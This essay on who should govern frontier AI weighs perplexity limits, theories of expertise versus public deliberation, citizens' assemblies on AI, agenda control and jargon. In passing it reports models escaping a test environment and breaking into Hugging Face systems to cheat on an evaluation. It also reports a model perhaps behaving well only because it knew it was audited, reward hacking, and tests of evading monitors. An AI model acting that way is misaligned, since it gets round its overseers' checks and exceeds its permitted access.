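A language model that always gave the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) says OpenAI reported a loss, also called log-perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If those figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall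 from 0.99 to 0.76 is a drop from about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1. That sounds like a very small change, so readers need help interpreting the number even after someone has explained what it measures.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. The paper proposes that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the proposal to a wider audience (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the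 first limit should be or who would check it.

"Model IQ" is a plainer term for a perplexity score, but it falsely suggests a scale shared by people and machines. A perplexity score doesn't show where human ability lies. Keller had warned two years earlier that IQ was a poor model for talking about AI because people so often misread it even in humans.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5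 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. A company near the limit could make its loss look worse, such as by changing how it ends pretraining, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. A limit might also push companies toward smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's automated audits found less misaligned behavior in its larger recent models, with scores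 falling from 3.19 for the smallest of four to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls that evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited.

OpenAI argues for limiting pretraining in particular because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the AI systems doing the monitoring would improve too. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the benchmark index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

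In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the leading downloadable models. If the same held for the big companies' private models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Press accounts have compared the proposal to a "speed limit". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses the comparison in its title, and in Faisal's headline Anthropic says that OpenAI's speed limit "won't work", a stronger claim than Kaplan's. The comparison is easy to grasp but wrong in two ways that matter. Speed is measured the same way in every car, but each company measures loss on its own data, so 0.24 at Anthropic can't be compared with 0.76 at OpenAI. The proposal would also limit how good a pretrained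 model may get, rather than how fast anyone may work. Voters who know only the comparison could back the proposal without learning that the rule might stop the weaker model and pass the stronger one.

### Precise rules with plain reasons

People who favor plain language can accept nearly all of this. They can leave the exact term in the rule and ask only for the reasons in ordinary words. Drink-driving law already works like this. The limit is set in milligrams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood, but the reason for it is that drunk drivers kill people, and nobody needs chemistry to argue that the limit is too high. Altman and Brockman's proposal similarly pairs a plain reason with a technical measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes the measures themselves plainly: how much AI research is done by AI, how well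 people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power.

A perplexity limit can be explained in plain language, but the explanation needs more than a slogan. It would have to cover GPT-4.5 and o3, which takes a paragraph but no mathematics. It would also have to tell people what they were permitting at each level. Drivers accept the blood-alcohol limit partly because researchers know roughly how crashes rise with each drink. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't list them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Until somebody can, experts won't be able to explain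 what a given limit would permit, in either plain or technical language.

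## Whether citizens or experts should decide

Even if nobody can predict what an AI model will be able to do at a given perplexity, somebody still has to decide whether to set a limit and what it should be. Altman and Brockman say society should decide. "Society" could mean a parliament, a regulator, the voters or a committee of computer scientists, and these groups would probably make different choices.

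In 2023 a group of social scientists argued that the public should take part in decisions about AI. They cited their own 2020 survey of Americans, in which only 27.8% would let scientists work without consulting the public, while 64.6% wanted the public to have a say in how society applies research. This is good evidence that most Americans want a say, but the survey was about science in general, came two years before ChatGPT, and didn't measure whether the public would make good decisions.

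Separating research from its applications also works badly for AI. A new drug can't hurt the public until somebody prescribes it, but the agent that escaped from OpenAI's closed environment in September 2026 was still in training. If citizens leave the research to scientists and vote only on its uses, they could miss the decision that matters most to anyone who fears losing control of AI.

### The case for leaving it to experts

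The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the best-known case against relying on the public in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He argued that citizens are poorly informed because of their circumstances, not because they are stupid. Modern government deals with tariffs, railways and treaties that hardly anyone sees first-hand, so people rely on simplified pictures in their heads, which they get largely from newspapers. Their jobs also leave them little time to learn more. Lippmann thought democratic theory assumed an "omnicompetent" citizen with an informed opinion on every public question. He said he had never met one, even among presidents and professors, and admitted that he fell short himself, although public affairs were his profession.

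Lippmann's argument is a serious objection to plain-language campaigns. Critics of the deficit model say that more information doesn't bring agreement, but Lippmann doubted that people could take in enough of it in the first place. He wrote that new problems appear faster than any teacher can master them. For example, readers who worked through the jargon guides of September 2026 had to start again in November, when the argument moved on to perplexity.

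Lippmann wanted bureaus of experts to establish the facts for officials, who would make the decisions. The public would mostly judge from outside, by backing the current leaders or replacing them. For AI, this might mean a government institute that tests models, a minister who acts on the results, and voters who remove the minister if things go wrong. That is a reasonable way to handle fraud or faulty software, but it is less reassuring for extinction, which voters could not respond to afterwards. Lippmann also wanted experts who didn't care which decision officials made, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it.

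In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl set out a stronger version of the case for rule by experts so that he could answer it. He called it guardianship, after Plato's proposal that a specially trained minority should rule. On this view, everyone already accepts that some people, such as children, aren't competent to govern themselves, and that passengers shouldn't vote on how to land a plane. Nuclear strategy is at least as difficult as flying, most citizens have never studied it, and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. Anyone who insists on competent pilots therefore has to explain why they don't insist on competent rulers. Dahl was a committed democrat, but he thought decisions about nuclear weapons had already largely escaped democratic control.

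Making Science Public's *Public engagement with AI* describes the same difficulty from a layperson's side. The blogger follows AI researchers online and mostly can't understand them, because their work rests on vector mathematics. An outsider may take "alignment" to mean making AI generally good or safe, while a researcher may be working on "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. The blogger doubts that better communication or a wider range of voices would easily close this gap.

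### Where the shoe pinches

The philosopher John Dewey admired Lippmann's analysis of the problem but rejected his solution. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", he wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Dewey thought that experts who lost touch with everyone else would become a class with interests of their own. In his view, citizens didn't need to be able to investigate issues themselves, as long as they could judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns.

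If Dewey is right, the blogger's trouble with vectors matters less than it seems. A person can see why it is worrying that Anthropic's best-behaved model was also the most aware of being tested, without knowing how anyone measured that awareness.

Brian Wynne's interviews with Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident are the standard example of experts who lacked practical knowledge that the people affected had. Officials misjudged how long caesium would stay in the grass, and the last of the British restrictions, which were supposed to last three weeks, ended in 2012. Officials also gave advice that no hill farmer could follow. They told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but the farmers needed that grass for winter feed. Someone suggested straw instead, but one farmer had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it. Scientists then fenced sheep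 into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the reason the farmers had given.

But the farmers knew about sheep, and couldn't have measured the caesium themselves. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that such people are experts without certificates. On this view, the Cumbrian case supports consulting more kinds of expert, which is different from asking the general public. Their argument seems right, and it applies to much of AI. An emergency dispatcher, for example, knows things about emergency calls that the engineer who automates them doesn't.

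Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Dewey's argument has the same limitation, because people can't say where a shoe pinches until they have put it on, and if Hubinger's fears are correct, they may not get a chance to complain. Experience is therefore a strong reason to consult the public about present harms, but a much weaker reason to consult them about extinction. The case for giving the public a say on extinction depends more on Dahl's reply to guardianship.

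### The values inside a technical decision

Dahl replied that governing well takes moral judgment about ends as well as technical knowledge of means. Training in physics or military strategy doesn't make anyone better at deciding whether to aim missiles at cities, or how much risk of war to accept to deter an invasion. He also thought the comparison with doctors and pilots was misleading, because a patient chooses a doctor for a limited purpose and can leave, while people who hand over political power to guardians may never get it back.

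An invented example shows how much of a technical decision about AI is really about values. Suppose a company wants to release a model that would speed up drug research but could also help someone build a biological weapon. Its experts estimate that releasing the model now would save 5,000 lives over the next year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

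0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

The model therefore saves 4,000 more lives than it costs on average, and the company releases it.

But 1,000 deaths is only an average. Either nobody dies in an attack or a million people do. Someone who thinks a million deaths at once is worse than a million deaths spread over many years could refuse the bet without getting any of the facts wrong.

The arithmetic also doesn't show who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. The new drugs would mostly help patients whose health services can afford them, and the company's shareholders would profit. A pandemic would reach people who gained nothing from the model and whom nobody had asked whether they accepted the risk.

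Suppose another three months of testing would halve the chance of an attack. During the delay, about 1,250 people would die whom the drugs would have saved, while the extra testing would prevent only 500 expected deaths. Many people would still want to wait, and a virologist has no special authority to tell them they are wrong.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* lists convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight among the values that conflict when AI agents act on people's behalf, and notes that decisions about them are "de facto being made" as companies deploy the agents. If these choices are not put to the public, product teams often make them instead.

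A defender of guardianship can reply that people need good estimates of risk to act on good values. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10, almost everyone would refuse to release the model, and if it were 1 in a million, most would probably accept. Citizens who believed the wrong figure could vote for something they would hate. This is the best argument left for expert leadership, but it is weaker when the experts' own estimates differ as widely as they do for AI. It also makes the dispute partly about whether ordinary people can learn enough to apply their values sensibly, which is a factual question.

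In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen at random, who would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choices. The citizens' panels on AI have been much smaller or much shorter, but they give some idea of how a minipopulus would work.

### Who sat on the panels and what they heard

Members of the public discussed AI in three recent panels. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met for four days in November 2025. In the same month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents online, according to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*. In spring 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, near Seattle, met for three weekends to advise on their local government's use of AI, according to KNKX's *Snohomish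 County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

The Swiss organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Only 734 people filled in the questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and available to attend. The organizers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some people who didn't feel familiar with AI, so the topic may have kept people out before any expert spoke. Among the volunteers, 49.2% had a degree, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. A weighted lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers, and 37.5% of the final panel had a degree.

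Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* recounts how the nonprofit Civic Genius recruited 40 residents in Snohomish County. It mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Of the 40 recruits, 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. They received $500 each for what Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* puts at around 40 hours of work, and Civic Genius provided childcare. One facilitator, Mackey Guenther, had previously collected public comments for a nearby city, where participants were often older, retired homeowners.

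A lottery can balance ages and incomes, but people who reply to a letter about AI presumably care about it more than their neighbors do. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, came to the Snohomish assembly because she was "very against AI". Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, used AI every day and hoped to help the county do the same.

Some members of the Snohomish assembly arrived unsure what a large language model was, while others worked in AI. They heard from professors of law and information technology, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They then read a list of AI tools that the county already used, including license plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to 911 operators. "Why are we here if they're already using this?" one member asked, adding an expletive. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart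 attack and struggling to make an AI operator understand.

No county employee spoke to the assembly, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members thought this was a mistake, because they were writing rules for people they hadn't heard from. The Cumbrian scientists made the reverse mistake when they, as experts, ignored the farmers' local knowledge.

One of the speakers was Al Hleileh, the head of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in public procurement. He told Barrett and Greene that the residents wanted to know whether a system could be wrong about a particular case, who was accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision about someone's benefits, and whether that person would ever find out. They didn't ask his usual questions about purchasing schedules and technical standards. Hleileh's company supported the article and helped write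 it, so his praise for the residents deserves some caution. But their questions are good ones, mostly about who suffers when a system fails.

### How their views changed

Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to "basically just stop everything", and left thinking that AI could help with services like translation. Raithatha moved in the opposite direction, telling Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, that he had begun to consider social effects he hadn't thought about at first. Their views grew closer, as supporters of such panels hope, but two people are too few to support a strong conclusion.

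The Swiss panel has better figures. An exit survey of 39 participants found a statistically significant improvement in their average opinion of AI. It is unclear whether this came from what they learned or from spending four pleasant days with AI researchers. A professor at the AI center that organized the event gave the main introductory lecture. The participants rated the hosts' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they may not have noticed the hosts' influence on them.

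A control group would help, because opinions also change with the news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with two control groups. The poll, on proposals from Colorado's AI law, compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

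People might also change their minds simply because others in the group sound confident. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in deliberating groups, found that the support people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but no stronger when their arguments were new. That fits the idea that people respond to reasons, though it is only a correlation, and people who justify their views well may also be persuasive in other ways.

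In the Stanford forum on agents, participants favored using them for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that 1,500 people in six countries, in two earlier forums, similarly accepted various uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed. These moderate, conditional opinions don't suggest that ordinary people panic when someone explains AI to them, though hardly any of the uses described were frightening.

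### What they recommended

Citizens can help decide how many mistakes residents should put up with from an AI system, which engineering alone can't settle. An argument in the Snohomish assembly shows this fairly clearly. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. If a system handled 1,000 applications for benefits, the first limit would allow up to 150 mistakes and the second up to 50.

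Engineers would have objected to both limits, because a single error rate combines very different mistakes. Wrongly refusing 50 people their benefits does a different kind of harm from wrongly paying 50. And a 5% error rate might be excellent for a translation tool but terrible for a system that directs ambulances. Over 95% of the assembly's members sensibly agreed that how often the county audits a system should depend on the system's risk. They also recommended that technical experts, residents and county employees sit together on an oversight board.

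A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 passed. Members agreed that humans should always make the final decisions and that the county should disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails. More than 95% wanted the county to tell people in "plainly stated language" when they are dealing with an AI system. The only unanimous recommendation, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, does not commit anyone to much. A proposal that AI should not replace a whole department or type of job got 79%, which means it failed by one vote if all 29 members voted.

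The Swiss panel's 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. It also asked for secure funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. That may well be good policy, but the proposal is less convincing because EPFL hosted the panel.

None of the three panels tested whether lay people can judge the risk of extinction, though the Swiss one came closest. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the assembly later called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. Its members summed this up in plain words as "AI, good servant, bad master". But the recorded topics of the experts' talks were mostly things like data, energy, regulation and Swiss research, and the proposals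 don't say how to keep a very capable system under control.

The organizers' choice of question decided much of this. Rhodes complained that the Snohomish facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centers. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, answered that they had to focus on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the Stanford forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should build them at all.

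### Whether anyone acted

Of the three, the Snohomish assembly had the best chance of changing a policy, because two county council members, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, had sponsored a resolution supporting it. Mead thought the assembly's members probably knew more about AI than any of the council members who would vote on their recommendations. He expected the council to amend some recommendations and drop others, but said it would be a disappointment if the council simply filed them away. The council formally recognized the assembly's work in July, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026).

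This recognition doesn't mean that the council adopted the assembly's 35 recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a November 2 public discussion with Mead and Nehring, describes the recommendations but doesn't mention that the council had adopted any. It may have done so by then, though an organization promoting the assembly would have had good reason to say so.

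The Swiss assembly's final report calls its proposals a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection, and names no authority that had agreed to respond to them. The Stanford forum's partners included Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, which could have changed their products right away. In the announcement of the results, Cohere's chief AI officer said that they underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta's vice president for AI policy praised public feedback. Neither named any change that their company would make.

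In an earlier exercise, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers, and later made a small change to the principles it used for Claude 3, adding one on respecting disability rights. The participants had more effect on a product than the Swiss or Snohomish panels did, but less opportunity to learn, because they voted on short statements online without days of briefing.

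*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes giving a citizens' assembly a much larger role. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang compare the race to build advanced AI to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. AI companies and governments might prefer a shared slowdown, but only if they believe their rivals are slowing down too. To believe that, they need a way to check on each other and a witness they all trust. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies could be that witness.

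This reason for involving citizens differs from Dewey's and Dahl's. It depends more on the assembly's independence than on its members' experience or values, so their lack of technical knowledge might matter less, provided that inspectors supplied the facts. But it would give a panel a far larger role than anyone has tried. The Snohomish assembly advised one county on the county's own software and had the support of two council members, yet four months later its organizers still had no new law to announce. A world assembly would have no council to report to, and it isn't clear why officials in Washington or Beijing would trust it more than they trust each other's inspectors.

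## The case that control of the agenda excludes people more than vocabulary does

At the Snohomish assembly, Jessica Rhodes's environmental recommendations ended up in an appendix because of the subject the facilitators chose, not because of jargon. Some critics similarly argue that a few companies, officials and prominent scientists set the subject of the national debate about AI, and that putting their documents into plain language wouldn't change who sets it.

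The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal used a model of votes on public spending to show that setting the alternatives gives power even when voters understand everything.

Here is an invented version for AI. The law requires no safety testing before a company releases a model, and the typical voter would like six months of it. A committee may put one proposal to the vote, and if it fails, the requirement stays at zero. The voter prefers whatever is closer to six months, so a proposal of x months passes if

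|x − 6| < |0 − 6|

That covers anything between 0 and 12 months. A committee friendly to the industry proposes one month, and the proposal passes. The voter understands every word of it but gets a sixth of the testing they wanted. Voting no to hold out for more makes sense only if they expect somebody to offer it.

The best-known real case comes from *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson argued that people in Gary were slow to raise the subject because U.S. Steel had built and dominated the city, even though the company said almost nothing about pollution. Two cities are a small sample, but it is hard to blame Gary's delay on jargon, because people can notice smoke without knowing any technical terms.

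### Discursive power

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists have too much "discursive power", the ability to shape debates. They also complain that "the terms of debate are simplified", so for them simple wording can be part of the problem.

Their evidence is a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. When researchers were asked what one thing worried them most, only 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. About four people named the public's lack of involvement.

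The executives who warn of extinction therefore don't speak for the whole field, but the other 96.6% don't necessarily dismiss the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still worry most about misuse. Adding the answers about alignment, safety, disempowerment and advanced AI would raise the share from 3.4% to at most 12%. Only about 5% of the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took place two years before the warnings of September 2026.

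Another survey result counts against the strongest version of the argument. Researchers given a list of harms picked the same top three as the British public had in 2023: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If a few leaders controlled what people worried about, extinction should have ranked higher. The leaders may have more control over what governments work on, which the survey didn't measure.

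In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examined 31 texts by technology commentators, mostly written for general readers in the year after ChatGPT's release. They argue that the texts portray AI as having a will of its own, hide the people who build it, and treat its future in ways that leave little room for democratic decisions. Some of the wording is very plain. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, writes, "They have memory. They have personality. They have creativity." But the study is a close reading of a hand-picked sample, so it can't show whether readers felt they had no say.

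### Which harms get a vocabulary

Companies and academics publish taxonomies, or sorted lists, of AI risks. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that these lists' "technical vocabularies that confer legitimacy" make them look like sets of facts, although somebody chose what to include. A listed risk gets a name, and often a test and a safeguard. Harms that don't fit are left for later, as are questions about who should compensate the people affected.

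Their best example comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for data to help them cheat on an evaluation. Reuters wrote of a "rogue" agent and the BBC of "out-of-control AI". Yet outside investigators described several human decisions that had contributed, though they treated governance as beyond their scope. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May.

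Domino and Weedon are right that the coverage drew attention away from those decisions. But "out-of-control AI", the phrase that obscured who made them, contains no jargon.

Technical vocabulary probably doesn't always favor catastrophic risks, either. "Algorithmic discrimination" is a technical term for a present harm, and Colorado's legislature built its 2024 AI law around it. Technical terms seem to lend legitimacy to concerns about any harm they describe. This supports Domino and Weedon's point, but makes it less specifically a criticism of the focus on extinction.

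Even two everyday words can lead to different remedies. Parra-Orlandoni (2026) argues in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* that "danger" raises questions of blame and of what must never happen, which can justify emergency powers, while "risk" leads to audits and reports. Anthropic used both approaches in September 2026, when Amodei warned of "catastrophic damage" and, six days later, the company announced that it was bringing in outside evaluators to test its safeguards. A citizen who takes the warning seriously may find the audit a strange response, but has no obvious way to ask for anything else.

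### Documents that nobody can read

Language plays no part in the clearest cases of exclusion. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a "voluntary" framework for the government to review advanced AI models before release. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported that agencies including the National Security Agency were to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models the framework covers. The White House said it had finished the framework by August 1, but didn't publish it.

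The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's concern that the executive branch can now choose which companies release their products, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, received a copy and said it revealed the framework "very partly".

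Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse, the names of the government's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all this. On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

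To withhold the framework, the government cited exemptions for classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. There is a decent reason to keep a test secret, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. It's harder to see why the legal authority has to be secret. A good editor could rewrite the seven pages in plain English in an afternoon, but would have to see them first. Marcus could presumably have understood the technical version, but was denied access like everyone else.

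Companies also keep drafts private. Anthropic circulated an AI bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

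Lobbyists often share drafts privately, and Congress would presumably have published the bill before voting on it. But by then its sponsors would have made many of the choices. Publication led Anthropic to promise a change without anyone having to simplify the text first.

### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Agencies "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

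The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That probably includes spam filters. The superintelligence that campaigners want governments to ban is far more capable than a spam filter. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Senator Bernie Sanders called for such a ban in the first week of December. In the government's new vocabulary, his call sounds like a demand to ban all AI.

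The White House says on the home page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence must now first explain that they mean something else by the word.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, describes a poll on Trump's Truth Social account that offered two names for AI, "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The question was easy to understand, but voters had no option to keep "artificial intelligence".

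The president's control over the word has limits, even though he called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Giella found federal pages that use both terms, including an Energy Department announcement that still used "AI" in its descriptions of six of the 12 listed projects. The president's order set no deadline for switching, so those pages may not violate it.

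### Are the warnings advertising?

Company leaders have issued some of the plainest warnings about AI. Critics suspect them of advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that attracts investors and customers. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but treats them as bad news.

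Critics often cite GPT-2, an early language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019, saying people might misuse it. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode fits that charge, but it also fits OpenAI's own account that it was experimenting with caution before the stakes rose.

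Some people in the industry seem to share the critics' concern about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 7% of researchers at companies named hype as their main worry, versus 4% of researchers elsewhere.

Anthropic answers that it is making a "calculated bet". It argues in the constitution it wrote for Claude that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. This explains how a company could believe its own warnings and still sell the product. Sam Altman has a simpler defense, which is that he gave his warning before he had an AI model to advertise. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

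So the claim that companies invented the danger to sell AI is weak. A sincere warning can still help sales, and it can help a company decide what happens next. Amodei's warning in September was public and easy to understand, but Anthropic's draft of what the government should do about such dangers was confidential. Critics of agenda control have more reason to object to that confidentiality than to the tone of the warnings.

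### Following the agenda and changing it

People who favor plain language can accept most of this and still reply that nobody can contest an agenda they can't follow. Once the Anthropic bill was public, the objections that The Next Web reported came from safety advocates, whose job includes reading such bills. A voter would first have to notice that the word "imminent" might stop the government from acting until a disaster was close. Protect Democracy's lawyers also knew which four things to ask for. When members of the Snohomish assembly read an understandable list of the county's AI tools, one of them immediately challenged the premise of the meeting.

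Both sides may be describing obstacles that people meet one after another. To affect a decision, a citizen has to be able to see the proposal, understand it, and get an answer from somebody with the power to change it. Rewriting a secret document helps nobody, and publishing an incomprehensible one helps only specialists. That would explain why each side can so easily find cases in which the other's remedy failed. (Carol Cohn's plain questions to nuclear strategists failed at the last step.)

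To find out which obstacle matters more, researchers would have to vary them separately. Suppose 100 counties were each about to write an AI policy, as Snohomish is. Half, chosen at random, would publish their draft in plain language and half in the usual official prose. Within each half, some counties would take comments only on the draft, while others would also let residents add subjects and would promise to answer each one publicly. The researchers would then count how many changes residents proposed and how many the counties adopted.

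If vocabulary is the main barrier, the plain drafts should lead to many more adopted changes even where officials kept control of the agenda. If agenda control matters more, plain drafts alone might bring in more comments but hardly affect the policies, while opening the agenda would change them even when the draft was hard to read. Plain wording might also work only in the counties that opened the agenda, in which case both barriers would matter. Experiments on readers are much cheaper, but they can test only whether jargon discourages people who already have the text.

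## Experiments on whether jargon puts non-experts off

Researchers have often tested how jargon affects readers, but rarely with the vocabulary of AI risk. One of the most direct tests, from Ohio State University, mentioned AI only in passing. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 American adults read three paragraphs online, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and bioprinting (the 3D printing of living tissue). Each paragraph had three sentences, which covered the background, how the technology works and its possible risks.

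About half the participants read paragraphs that each contained ten technical terms. The rest read versions of the same length with simpler words in place of those terms. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example. In the jargon version, the surgical robot works because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction". In the plain version, it works because of "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky". The researchers treated "AI" itself as jargon and replaced it with "programming", a vaguer word, so even these careful translations weren't exact.

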